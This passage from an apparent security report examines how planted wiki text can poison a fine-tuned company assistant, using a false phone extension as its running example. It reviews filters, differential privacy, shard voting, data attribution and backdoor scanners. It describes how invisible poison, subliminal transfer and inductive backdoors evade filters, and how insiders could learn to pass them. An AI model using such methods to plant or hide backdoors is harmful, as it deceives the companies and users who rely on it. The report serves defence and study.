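The probabilities depend only partly on the number of examples. A contractor could place only 20 examples through the finance pages, but planting a false contact may take very few, and the chance to steal a payment is a motive. The probability is highest for support answers because anyone who can open a ticket can write to them, and lowest for the policies because only 15 named owners can edit them.

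Some parts of this ranking are more reliable than others. If each expected loss could be ten times too high or too low, the engineering guides would still rank above the policies, because engineering's expected loss would be at least $10,000 and the policies' at most $1,000. But finance or support could be a greater risk than engineering. The company can safely leave the policies until last, but it shouldn't neglect finance just because of a tenfold difference between two guesses.

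The ranking also depends on decisions made outside the wiki. If the company left the pages and contractors' access unchanged but required a person to approve each command, the possible loss from the engineering guides might fall to $1 million. Their expected loss would then be $10,000, the same as for finance and support.

Delaney and colleagues warn that false precision is worse than openly stated uncertainty. They also recommend that a risk report include the strongest arguments against its conclusions. In this table, the company could mark each figure as a measurement or a judgment and add a range. An argument against the 1 in 10 figure for the support answers might be that it is probably too high, because customers write most tickets about real problems and have little to gain from changing the model.

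### What the estimate leaves out

The table covers one writer at a time. Ten accounts that each write 30 pages over 60 working days would together match the contractor's 300 pages. Each would write only one page every two days, so a limit on each author might not stop them. The accounts could belong to several people, or to one person who also controls a bot and a stolen login. AI agents pose a similar problem even without coordinating. If 20 agents run on the same model, they may share a fault and write similar text, so the company should count them as one writer.

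The formula also assumes that the attacker can't study the filter. Banerjee and Aarne warn that insiders may be able to examine it and write text that gets through. An insider gains more from this when the filter is more accurate. Learning to pass a filter that stops half of planted examples would raise the contractor's total from 50 to 100, while learning to pass one that stops 99% would raise it from 1 to 100. Tests with marked text don't reveal this danger, because nobody has adapted that text to the filter.

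Counting edits can also make the estimate too low. If 200 selected pages display the same contact list, $T$ should be 200 for a single change to that list, which gives about 133 examples instead of less than one.

Finally, the table assumes that text in a space affects only what the model says about that space's subject. But the company trains one model on all 40,000 pairs, and a guest could write about supplier payments on a client project page. The possible loss from the client pages would then be the $1 million listed for finance, not $100,000. The ranking is more reliable if reviewers also look for pages whose subject doesn't belong in their space.

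## Which controls lower the risk, and where do they fail?

Planted text passes through several stages between a wiki page and a trained model, and a company can add a control at each one. The early controls take fairly few resources but depend on people noticing that something is wrong. Some later controls have mathematical guarantees but can make the model much worse at its job. Whether a control works also depends on what the attacker plants. A limit that stops a backdoor needing dozens of examples may not stop one false phone extension.

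### Approved spaces, review and waiting periods

The simplest control is to train only on approved spaces. If the example company excluded its support answers, which customers can write to through the ticket bot, it would lose 6,000 pages and about 8,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data. The assistant could still retrieve those pages. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, part of a list of AI risks from a non-profit security organisation, similarly suggests keeping information from users in a searchable database, where staff can change it without retraining the model.

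Approving a space doesn't make its text safe if contractors can still edit there. The company also has to restrict editing and review what earlier editors wrote.

Reviewing each revision before it can be used for training is slow, and a reviewer who reads that the accounts team is on extension 4410 will see nothing odd about it. The review works only if reviewers must check the number against a source the contractor can't edit, such as the telephone system's records.

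With a waiting period, the connector takes only text that has been on a page for some minimum time. This removes most of the advantage of timing an edit to land just before the export. If the wait is 14 days, an edit that a colleague fixes within two weeks is never exported. The wait would not have stopped 4410, which had been on its page for months.

The waiting period also delays corrections. Suppose the payroll manager had replaced 4410 with the right number on 25 August. On 1 September, a connector set to take the newest revision at least 14 days old would still have used the one with 4410. A safer rule is to leave out any page with a recent unreviewed edit and let reviewed corrections through immediately. However, the dataset would then lose some of the company's most up-to-date pages, and anyone with editing rights could keep a page out by making a small edit every week.

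### Limits on each author

Once the engineers have the text, they can limit how much comes from any one person. In the earlier estimate, the contractor wrote 300 pages, engineers selected 75, and 50 examples got through the filter. If the engineers sampled at most 10 pages from each author, the contractor would have about 13 examples before filtering and 7 after. Seven is fewer than the roughly 20 to 90 examples at which simple backdoors began to work in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests.

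A second account doubles the total to about 13 examples after filtering, and 14 accounts would reach 90. The limit therefore works fairly well against one aggrieved contractor but poorly against someone who can create guest accounts or bots. It also does little about 4410, which may need only one or two pairs.

A per-author limit mostly removes the work of the people who write the most. In *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained on about 240,000 emails that investigators made public after the American energy company Enron collapsed. The median sender had written two of them, and the most prolific had written 5,049. A limit of 10 emails per sender would leave more than half of the senders unaffected but remove 99.8% of the most prolific sender's emails. On a wiki, the most prolific author might be the technical writer whose pages are the most reliable. The company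 could give named authors a higher limit if someone else reviews their pages.

Bots need different treatment because a limit of 10 on the ticket bot would remove nearly all support answers, while exempting the bot would leave customers with no limit. The engineers should count each ticket against the customer who wrote it.

The direct evidence for limiting how many documents each author contributes comes from privacy research. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) measured how well an outsider could tell whether a particular person's writing was in the fine-tuning data, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. For artificial test users in a set of news articles, the score fell from 77% with 100 documents per user to almost 50% with five. This suggests that a limit reduces the trace one person leaves on a model, but the study didn't test what a deliberate attacker could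 do with five documents. According to the paper, such limits also suit only applications with plenty of data and many users.

### Differential privacy

User-level differential privacy turns the author limit into a guarantee. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only because one of them includes all of a certain person's text. A training method $\mathcal{A}$ has the guarantee if, for every set $S$ of possible trained models,

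$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[\mathcal{A}(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. Researchers use the inequality to protect people's privacy, but it also limits how much a poisoner can influence the model, because it holds whatever the person wrote. Let $S$ be the set of models that give callers a fraudster's number, and suppose that training without the contractor's text would produce one with probability one in a million. With $\varepsilon = 1$, adding that text keeps the probability below three in a million, plus $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the limit is about 0.3%, plus $\delta$.

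One way to train with this guarantee is to pick a random group of people at each step and compute a change to the model from each person's texts. The software shrinks any change that exceeds a set size, averages the changes, and adds enough random noise to hide any one person's contribution.

The noise makes the model worse. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on the Enron emails, treating each sender as one user. The table combines their perplexity results, where lower is better, with the limits that follow from the inequality when $\delta$ is left out:

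| $\varepsilon$ | Most that one account can multiply a behaviour's probability by | Most that two accounts can | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | No limit | No limit | 18.6 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 8.9 million | 28.3 |
| 3 | 20 | 403 | 31.0 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 33.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 35.1 |

The weakest guarantee already causes more than half of the loss, and it would hardly restrict an attacker with two accounts. A company that accepts that loss might as well accept a slightly larger one to get an $\varepsilon$ of 1. The loss was smaller on a set of book summaries, where perplexity rose from 24.1 to 27.3 at $\varepsilon = 1$, with each book treated as a user. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so these figures are a poor guide to the loss for a current model.

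### Voting between separately trained models

Another way to get a guarantee is to split the dataset into separate parts, called shards, train a model on each, and give the answer that most of the models choose. Each training example is in only one shard, so it can change at most one vote. If the leading answer has $V_1$ votes and the next has $V_2$, altering $k$ examples can't change the result as long as

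$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k + 1.$$

When a model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by two. If 400 of 500 models choose one answer and 50 choose the runner-up, the result is safe against up to 174 altered examples.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended this method from classification to generated text. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of an agent choosing software tools into 500 shards and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each shard. For the median test question, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different tool. This bound is close to the maximum possible with 500 shards.

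The combined models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the same model before fine-tuning. A single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples might have scored higher, so those figures don't measure how much the splitting lowers accuracy. Answering also took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3 seconds. Running the models in parallel would remove the delay but would require much more hardware.

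Free text is harder to protect than a choice between tools, because the models can word the same answer in many ways. In a test with 20 shards, the basic method could guarantee, on average, about the first six tokens of a reply if one training example was altered, and less than one token if nine were. Real attacks did less damage than the guarantees allow for. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the training data, the success rate of the attack that worked best on a single model fell from 48.9% to 5.7% with the defense. They list backdoors with triggers among the open problems.

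The example company could put all of one author's text in the same shard, so that the guarantee would be measured in accounts instead of examples. The contractor would then control only one of the 500 votes, however many pages they wrote.

Differential privacy and voting both suppress anything that only one person has written, which is a serious weakness for a wiki. If only the payroll manager's page gives the correct number, training with differential privacy would hide that number along with 4410. Voting would suppress her number too, because almost none of the models would have been trained on her page. These methods suit general habits, such as how to answer politely or which tool to use, but retrieval is better for facts that depend on one expert.

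### What content filters catch

Content filters look for signs of poison in the text itself. One kind flags words that appear unusually often, and another uses a language model to judge the examples. Both work well when the poison is visible. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), both removed every poisoned example from a dataset whose trigger was a strange word. On clean data, the word filter wrongly flagged 3.6% of examples and the judge 7.8%. At the judge's rate, the example company would have to check or discard about 3,100 good pairs.

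Draganov and colleagues then tested poison without any visible sign. They fine-tuned models on short, ordinary answers to everyday requests, such as a temperature conversion. Another model with a hidden preference for some subject wrote these answers, and the researchers removed anything that referred to the subject. The fine-tuned models picked up the preference anyway. No filter found more than 5.8% of the poisoned examples, roughly the rate at which the filters flag clean ones.

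The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the subject when asked for its favourite in a category, such as religion. Models trained on clean answers almost never named it.

| Subject | A random 10% of examples removed | Filtered by a judge that knew the attack and the subject | Every answer paraphrased by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
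| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Paraphrasing helped most, but the attacks usually still had a strong effect. Another defense was a classifier trained on samples of the poison, which no real defender would have. It stopped one of the four attacks on the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

This work built on subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model could acquire a preference for owls by training on strings of numbers generated by a model with that preference. According to Draganov and colleagues, the effect almost disappeared when the two models belonged to different families. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that the ordinary method transferred a simple preference to a meaningful degree in only one of four models tested, and failed to transfer a more complex idea, that AI is superior to humans. Phantom Transfer is more worrying because it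 worked across model families, including from Google's Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

### Could a wiki editor plant invisible poison?

Phantom Transfer needs a very large share of the data. In most of the tests, every training example came from the model with the hidden preference. In tests with mixed data, 2,000 poisoned examples in 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in 10,000, so the share mattered rather than the number, unlike in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The contractor's 100 pairs are only 0.25% of the example company's 40,000, and a language model rewrites the contractor's pages before training. An ordinary wiki editor is therefore very unlikely to meet these conditions.

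The conversion model could meet them, because it writes all 40,000 pairs. In a similar test in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a model with a preference for tigers paraphrased an ordinary dataset under instructions to keep the meaning, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct picked up the preference by training on the result. If the example company has last year's assistant write this year's pairs, a preference that someone planted in the old assistant could pass to the new one without appearing in any sentence. The two assistants are also likely to share a base model, which makes the transfer easier. Using an unrelated model for the conversion lowers the risk, although Phantom Transfer shows that some risk remains.

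Inductive backdoors, which Betley and colleagues described in December 2025, are more plausible on a wiki. Banerjee and Aarne explain that the model learns both the trigger and the harmful behaviour by generalising, so neither has to appear in the training data. Each training example can look harmless on its own, and a contractor could write such pages. But enough of the pattern would also have to survive selection and rewriting, and the contractor couldn't test the result without a copy of the pipeline.

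Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique for detecting inductive backdoors, but results on related data are a little more encouraging. Draganov and colleagues tested their filters on two datasets from Betley and colleagues. A judge told what to look for removed every poisoned example from both, while the word filter caught all the poisoned examples in one and none in the other. A company wouldn't normally know what to look for, but it can at least have reviewers read each low-privilege author's pages together, because a pattern spread over 30 pages won't be visible on any one of them.

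### Checks on the conversion

The conversion model should treat everything on a page as material to describe, never as a request to carry out. Engineers can mark the start and end of the page, tell the model to ignore any instructions between the marks, convert one page at a time, and give the model no tools. They can also require a fixed output format consisting of a question, an answer and the sentence that supports it. These measures limit the damage from a prompt injection but can't rule one out.

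Each pair then needs checking against its page. Ordinary software can check that every phone number, web address and command in an answer also appears in the captured text. This would catch a conversion model that turned 4410 into 4401, or an answer recommending a website that isn't on the page. A second model can check whether the supporting sentence implies the answer, which takes another 40,000 requests. It should receive only that sentence and the pair, so that an instruction elsewhere on the page can't influence it.

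Both checks would accept 4410, because the number is on the page. They catch errors made during conversion, so the company has to catch false pages before conversion.

### Source tags

Engineers can put a tag in front of each training text to identify its source, in the hope that the model will learn more from reliable sources. The integrity label from the write-access audit could serve as this tag.

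Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model would learn, without being told, which tag marked reliable statements. They gave famous people made-up aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements of whom each alias stood for, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Statements with one random tag always agreed with the answers, and those with another tag never did. The team then trained the model on new statements, all of them true. When answering questions, the model relied more on those with the reliable tag.

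The difference was small, and the model still partly learned statements with the unreliable tag. In one test, statements with a tag the model had never seen affected its answers more than those with the reliable tag, and the team couldn't explain why. A company therefore can't assume that text from an unfamiliar source will affect a model less than text from a reliable one.

A trusted tag can also help an attacker. When one tag had been reliable often enough, the model learned false statements with that tag more readily than true statements with an unreliable tag. If the contractor's number got past a careless reviewer and received the company's top tag, the tag could make the model more likely to learn it.

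Other experiments support the basic idea. *Taken out of context* (2023) gave models conflicting descriptions of invented chatbots from two news sources, and the models learned to give the more reliable source's answer in every condition tested. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on invented biographies mixed with seven times as much junk. The junk cut how much useful knowledge the models could store by a factor of 20. With a special token in front of every useful text, the loss was only a factor of two, although the models were given no explanation of the token. But junk takes up a model's capacity without contradicting the useful text, so this second result is weaker evidence about false statements.

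Tags are easy to add. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put web addresses in front of pretraining documents and reported up to 33% faster training. But *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that on some tasks, tags made models worse at inferring the kind of text from a short passage. None of these experiments tested tags against a backdoor, so for now they are best treated as an addition to the other controls.

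### Inoculation prompting

If engineers suspect a backdoor but can't find it, they can try to stop the model from learning it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour to each training example, then used the trained model without the instruction. They suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising during training, so the model changes less overall.

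One test of inoculation used 12,000 coding examples, half of which had a trigger in the request and insecure code in the answer. Without inoculation, the trigger made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The backdoor became much weaker when the instruction added during training told the model to behave badly only if the request contained an unusual token. The instruction didn't name the trigger, and nobody had to identify the poisoned examples. Instructions that didn't mention any kind of trigger worked far less well.

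An engineer therefore has to guess what kind of trigger to describe. A supplier's name isn't an unusual token in a finance assistant, so the same wording might not help there. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *Inoculation Adapters* that the method can also introduce surprising backdoors of its own, and Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Inoculate Everything* that it can hinder the learning that engineers want. The method is hard to justify for a dataset that engineers have no particular reason to suspect.

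### People and procedures

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that nobody be able to change a dataset alone. They want the same rule for filters, because an insider could swap a good filter for a weaker one. Whoever reviews a change needs something they can realistically check, such as a one-page comparison with the previous dataset rather than a list of 40,000 pairs. The comparison could show new authors, authors whose share has grown sharply, and pairs that differ from their approved text.

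Two-person approval stops an engineer from secretly adding a file to the dataset, but it does much less to stop a wiki editor, who never asks anyone to change the dataset. The connector collected 4410 on schedule, and both approvers would have seen a routine update.

Just as nobody should approve their own pages, the people who build a filter shouldn't decide which sources may skip it. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest dividing the filtering stages between teams, so that no single insider understands the whole pipeline. They acknowledge that this slows the work, may produce worse filters, and concentrates power in the few people who do see everything. A company with three engineers on the project can't divide them that way, but its security team could run the filter tests.

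In those tests, the security team adds known bad samples that the filter should catch. Suppose the filter normally catches 99% of these, and the team adds 20. A healthy filter will usually catch all 20. If someone has weakened it so that it catches only half, the chance of it still catching at least 19 is about 1 in 50,000. A small test can therefore reveal serious tampering, but not kinds of poison that the filter could never catch. The team also has to remove any samples that get through before training starts, so that the test doesn't poison the model.

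### Official guidance and the law

The most direct official guidance is *AI Data Security*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA released in May 2025 with the National Security Agency, the FBI and international partners. It has ten recommendations, mainly for government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre* lists the first three: use reliable sources and keep a signed record of provenance, verify data with hashes, and put digital signatures on trusted revisions. Hashes and signatures would expose changes made after capture, but not 4410.

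OWASP recommends tracking data's origins, versioning datasets, vetting suppliers, filtering out anomalies and testing models with simulated attacks. It makes no recommendation about who may edit an internal source before the company collects it. It also recommends monitoring training loss for signs of poisoning. That may falsely reassure a company, because the loss showed no sign of the backdoor in Pallakonda and colleagues' experiment.

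NIST, the US standards agency, covers poisoning in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, has an entry for poisoned training data. A security team can use both to check that its plan covers the known kinds of attack, but neither specifies how much poisoned data a company should be able to withstand.

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these controls a legal duty for high-risk systems. Article 10 requires developers to manage their training data properly, including its origin and how they collected it. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. These rules would not normally cover an assistant that answers questions about expenses, but they could cover one that helps choose job applicants or evaluate staff. They were originally due to apply to such uses from 2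 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest, so a company should confirm which date is in force.

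## If a model misbehaves, can the responsible page be found and its effect removed?

Some companies will learn about a planted text only from their model's answers. Suppose a clerk at the example company asks the assistant who confirms a supplier's new bank details. The assistant gives extension 4410, and the clerk calls it and becomes suspicious of the person who picks up. An investigator should first repeat the question with the assistant's document search switched off. If the answer no longer includes 4410, the number probably came from a live page, and correcting that page should fix the answer. If the answer still includes it, the model either learned the number in training or made it up.

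### Searching the snapshot

The easiest next step is to search the stored snapshot and dataset for 4410. This finds page 48151 and pair 27,314 within seconds, and the provenance record links the number to the contractor's edit. But a match alone is weak evidence, because the model could have generated the number by chance. If the snapshot contains 2,000 different four-digit numbers, a random one has a one-in-five chance of appearing in it. A match in a sentence about supplier bank details is much stronger evidence.

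Search works less well when a behaviour has no distinctive wording. An assistant that always recommends one supplier may have learned this from 40 pages, none of which states the preference outright. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) cites earlier research in which the training examples that most influenced an answer were often not the ones that most obviously contained the information.

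### Retraining without one source

A more direct test is to retrain the model without the suspect source and ask the same question again. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *MathaMAGICal*, using a 152-million-parameter model learning arithmetic. Its training text was half web pages and half arithmetic, in four formats. The team resumed training from a saved copy 18 times, removing either one kind of text or an equal amount chosen at random, with three runs for each choice.

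After random training text was removed, the model solved 148 of 200 test problems. This is the baseline for comparison because any model may get worse when it has less to train on. Without worked examples the model solved none, and without simple facts such as "412 + 6 = 418" it solved 126. Removing code or written-out procedures made little difference. Removing web text raised the score by 15 problems, but this result is hard to interpret even with the baseline, because the removal also raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining text from 50% to 57%.

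The example company could remove each of its five groups of wiki spaces in turn and retrain. With a random control and three runs of each, this would also take 18 training runs. The repeats are worthwhile because chance can affect the results a lot, as it did in Pallakonda and colleagues' experiment.

If the engineers don't suspect a particular page, they can remove half of the pages, check whether the behaviour goes away, and keep halving whichever half causes it. Fifteen rounds are enough to find one page among 30,000. This only works if one page is responsible. If two pages in different halves can each cause the behaviour, it persists whichever half the engineers remove.

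### Estimating influence without retraining each time

Data attribution tries to predict the result of such removals from a single training run. The classical tool is the influence function. Give each training example $i$ a weight $w_i$, which is 1 if the engineers use it normally and 0 if they leave it out. Let $f(w)$ be the trained model's loss on the answer "4410", which is low when the model considers that answer likely. The influence of example $i$ is the rate at which $f$ changes as its weight moves slightly away from 1. For a set of examples $S$, the predicted effect of removal is

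$$f(\text{without } S) - f(\text{with } S) \approx -\sum_{i \in S} \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}.$$

If pair 27,314 has an influence of −0.8, removing it should raise the loss by 0.8. That multiplies the probability of "4410" by $e^{-0.8}$, or about 0.45, so a model that gave this answer 90% of the time would give it about 40% of the time.

The formula assumes that the effect is linear and that the contributions of individual examples add up. Backdoors can break both assumptions. If a contractor planted 200 examples and 100 would have been enough, removing any single one changes almost nothing, so each could have an influence near zero. The investigator should therefore also measure the effect of removing larger groups, such as everything one account wrote, by retraining the model without them.

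Calculating the influences is easy for simple statistical models but hard for neural networks, so older methods had to approximate them. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculate them exactly by working backwards through the training run, one update at a time. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2B on instruction data, retrained it without random 1% subsets of that data, and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. The correlation was 0.97, while two older methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%.

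MAGIC takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model for each answer the investigator wants to explain, so explaining a hundred strange answers would take as much as 300 to 500 training runs. The older methods were 20 to 100 times slower for a single answer in an image-recognition test, but their total compute hardly rises with the number of answers. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces MAGIC's compute by using each backward pass to handle a weighted combination of answers. It estimates the training data's influence on every answer from a few well-chosen combinations.

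MAGIC also needs an exact replay of the training run, with the same data order and random choices. A company that might use it later should save these along with the snapshot. The training process must also be "smooth", meaning that a small change in an example's weight has a small, regular effect. Some ordinary training setups need changes to meet this condition.

Long training runs are also a problem for MAGIC. When Lee and colleagues tested it on a full run of 30,518 updates on a smaller model, 45% of the scores grew too large for the computer to represent. After they limited the growth, the predictions were barely better than chance, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.22. Over stretches of 100 updates on the larger model, the typical correlation was at least 0.86, and at least 0.99 in three of the four stretches. One pass over 40,000 pairs takes 78 updates in batches of 512 pairs, but 625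 in batches of 64. The company's choice of batch size could therefore affect whether MAGIC works, although these models were trained from scratch and fine-tuning may cause fewer problems. The safest course is to remove a few random subsets of the data, retrain, and check the predictions before relying on them.

### The animal-welfare edits to Wikipedia

The closest public parallel to tracing the effect of wiki edits is a June 2026 study in which Brazilek and colleagues used data attribution on a real editing campaign by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians. These volunteers add sourced material about animal welfare to Wikipedia articles on restaurants, supermarkets, politicians and similar subjects. They had made 125 edits to 115 articles, within Wikipedia's rules.

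The first test used TrackStar, a method that ranks training texts by how closely the change each would make to a model matches the change that would help with a question. The team paired 36 animal-welfare sections with 36 other sections from the same articles, then ranked them for 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 general questions about the same subjects, such as how many stores a supermarket has. TrackStar measures similarity, so a high rank doesn't prove that a text changed the model.

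The second test used MAGIC, which does estimate the effect of removal. The team fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 118 sections from the campaign and 118 random Wikipedia passages, shuffling them in five orders.

| Test | Share from the campaign, animal-welfare questions | Share from the campaign, general questions | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar, top 5 texts, Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 52% | 50% |
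| MAGIC, top 10 texts, Llama 3.2 1B | 100% in all five orders | 40–60% | 50% |

In each of ten runs, the team checked MAGIC's predictions by removing five subsets of the documents, and the predicted ranking was right every time. Five removals have only 120 possible rankings, so one correct ranking is weak evidence, but ten in a row are unlikely to be luck.

In the third test, the team trained one model on the campaign's text and another on the random passages. On the animal-welfare text, the first model had a perplexity of 8.4, 32% lower than the second model's 12.4. The original model scored 11.9. The abstract describes the test text as held out from training, but the methods section describes testing the models on the same two sets of text they were trained on. If the methods section is right, part of the improvement is memorisation.

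The study shows convincingly that the edits affected a small model's predictions on the edits' subject, but its evidence that they changed commercial chatbots' answers is much weaker. The MAGIC test compared animal-welfare text with unrelated text, so any writing about animal welfare might have had as much effect as the campaign's. The test also measured how well the model predicted text, and nobody checked what the model said in conversation.

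Brazilek and colleagues argue that the largest models would dilute the effect by a factor of only two to five. But their calculation starts from about a trillion tokens of pretraining, while the influence they measured came from fine-tuning on 236 documents, half of them from the campaign, so the real dilution could be far greater. The authors also have an interest in the answer. Gnauck belongs to the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, and the authors disclose ties to animal-welfare research organisations and recommend this kind of editing to advocacy groups as a cheap way to influence AI.

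Fine-tuning on a company wiki resembles the experiment much more than pretraining a commercial chatbot does, so a company can use a similar design. It could compare passages by contractors with other passages from the same pages, and ask the model both finance questions and unrelated questions about the same suppliers. If the contractors' text ranks high only for the finance questions, the ranking probably reflects what they wrote about finance.

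The company should be more careful about naming a single page. The most consistent section in the study reached the top ten in four of the five orders, and several others did so in three. Lee and colleagues found even less agreement between runs. Their rankings of individual pieces of text had almost no correlation, although the patterns for whole kinds of text did repeat. MAGIC can still describe what happened in the run that produced the faulty model, if the company can replay it, but a ranking from a new run with a different order is a poor basis for accusing anyone.

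In the Wikipedia study, text with concrete details, such as a dated promise to stop using battery-cage eggs, ranked high most consistently. Short statements of a politician's position mattered less. The study tested one small model, but the result gives reviewers a reason to start with pages containing specific names, numbers and dates.

### Was a dataset used at all?

Sometimes a company only wants to know whether a model was trained on certain pages. It may suspect that a vendor trained on its wiki without permission, or that pages it meant to exclude were used anyway. Two methods can answer this using only the model's replies.

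Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, hide markers in the documents before training. Each marker is made of invisible characters and has two parts, a cue and a reply. A model that has trained on enough marked documents will often complete the cue with the reply. The documents' owner also tests unused markers to measure how often a match happens by chance.

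The team usually marked 40 documents in a dataset of 1,000 and fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models. It detected 29 of 30 markers, and no unused marker appeared in any of more than 100,000 attempts. Adding unmarked documents until the marked ones made up 0.25% of the dataset didn't steadily weaken detection. As in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments, the number of documents seems to matter more than their share of the dataset.

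The markers are lost if a cleaning step strips out invisible characters, and may be lost if a model substantially rewrites the text. The example company's conversion model would probably remove them, but they might survive in support messages that become training pairs unchanged. The paper makes no claims about large-scale pretraining.

*Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no preparation. It gives the model neutral prompts and compares the output with the owner's documents in meaning and word choice. On medical and legal data, it correctly identified 95.6% of the models that had used the owner's data and wrongly flagged 4.4% of the others. It usually worked even when the trainer had paraphrased everything. Both rates are averages over the decision thresholds that performed well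 on the same datasets, so results on a company's own text will probably be somewhat worse.

The fingerprint becomes faint when the owner's text is a small part of a larger mixture. It might reveal that a vendor trained mainly on the company's wiki, but it would be unlikely to detect one contractor's 100 pairs among 40,000. Neither method can identify a malicious author. Li's team got 50 different markers to work in one dataset, so a company could give each wiki space its own. These markers would show which spaces the model had trained on, but not which page caused a bad answer or whether its writer meant harm.

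### Looking for a backdoor in the model

An investigator may have a suspicious model and no snapshot at all. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft for this situation. It needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs. Backdoored models tend to repeat their poisoned training examples when prompted this way.
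2. It looks for strings of characters that keep recurring in those outputs.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary questions and measures three effects. A trigger tends to make the model process it separately from the rest of the question, make the output more predictable, and change the output a great deal.
4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them sets off a clear change in behaviour.

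The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor produced one fixed sentence, and five of the six whose backdoor made them write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 21%. The tested models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The team created 45 of the 47 backdoored models itself, using just two planted behaviours. When the scanner missed a backdoor, the trigger either had not stood out among the recurring strings or had not made the final ten.

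An approximate trigger is often enough, since many backdoors respond to part of the real one. But the scanner mainly looks for fixed strings, and an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the planted response is always the same, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

On a wiki, a topic or a supplier's name is a more likely trigger than a strange string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first assumption on a model whose trigger was an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs generated without a question was related to the backdoor, and that output wouldn't have activated it. The scanner also wouldn't help with 4410, because a false answer to an ordinary question isn't a backdoor.

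If the company already knows what the bad behaviour is, it can search for whatever triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers based on meaning, such as a particular year. Their methods worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains the poisoned model to output its own trigger.

### Responding to a bad page

Once the company has good reason to blame page 48151, people will want to delete the page and the model. Doing that first could destroy the evidence. A safer order is:

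1. **Preserve the evidence.** The company makes read-only copies of the snapshot, the dataset, the model, the training settings and the logs, and suspends any automatic deletion. Copilot Tuning has a trap here. According to Microsoft, deleting a tuned agent also deletes its model and its snapshot. An administrator can block or disable the agent instead, which stops people from using it straight away and keeps the data. If a model can move money or run commands, the administrator should block it before doing anything else.

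2. **Find everything downstream.** Investigators trace forward from the edit to every page that displayed the number, every pair made from those pages, and every model trained on those pairs. They also look for datasets that the faulty assistant helped to write, and for documents in which employees saved its answers. C-0291's other edits need checking too. The contractor may have made an honest mistake, or somebody may have stolen the account, so login records belong in the evidence.

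3. **Withdraw the affected models.** Staff can go back to an earlier version or use document search alone. The conversation logs show who received 4410, and the finance team can then check any supplier payments that those people handled.

4. **Remove the text.** Editors correct the page, and engineers take the bad pairs out of every working dataset and exclude the bad revision from future exports. The preserved copies stay as they are. None of this changes the model that is already trained, as Microsoft confirms for Copilot Tuning.

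5. **Retrain and test.** Engineers ask the new model the clerk's question in many different wordings. If 4410 appears in none of 300 independent tests, the true rate for questions of that kind is probably below 1%.

### Retraining, clean training and unlearning

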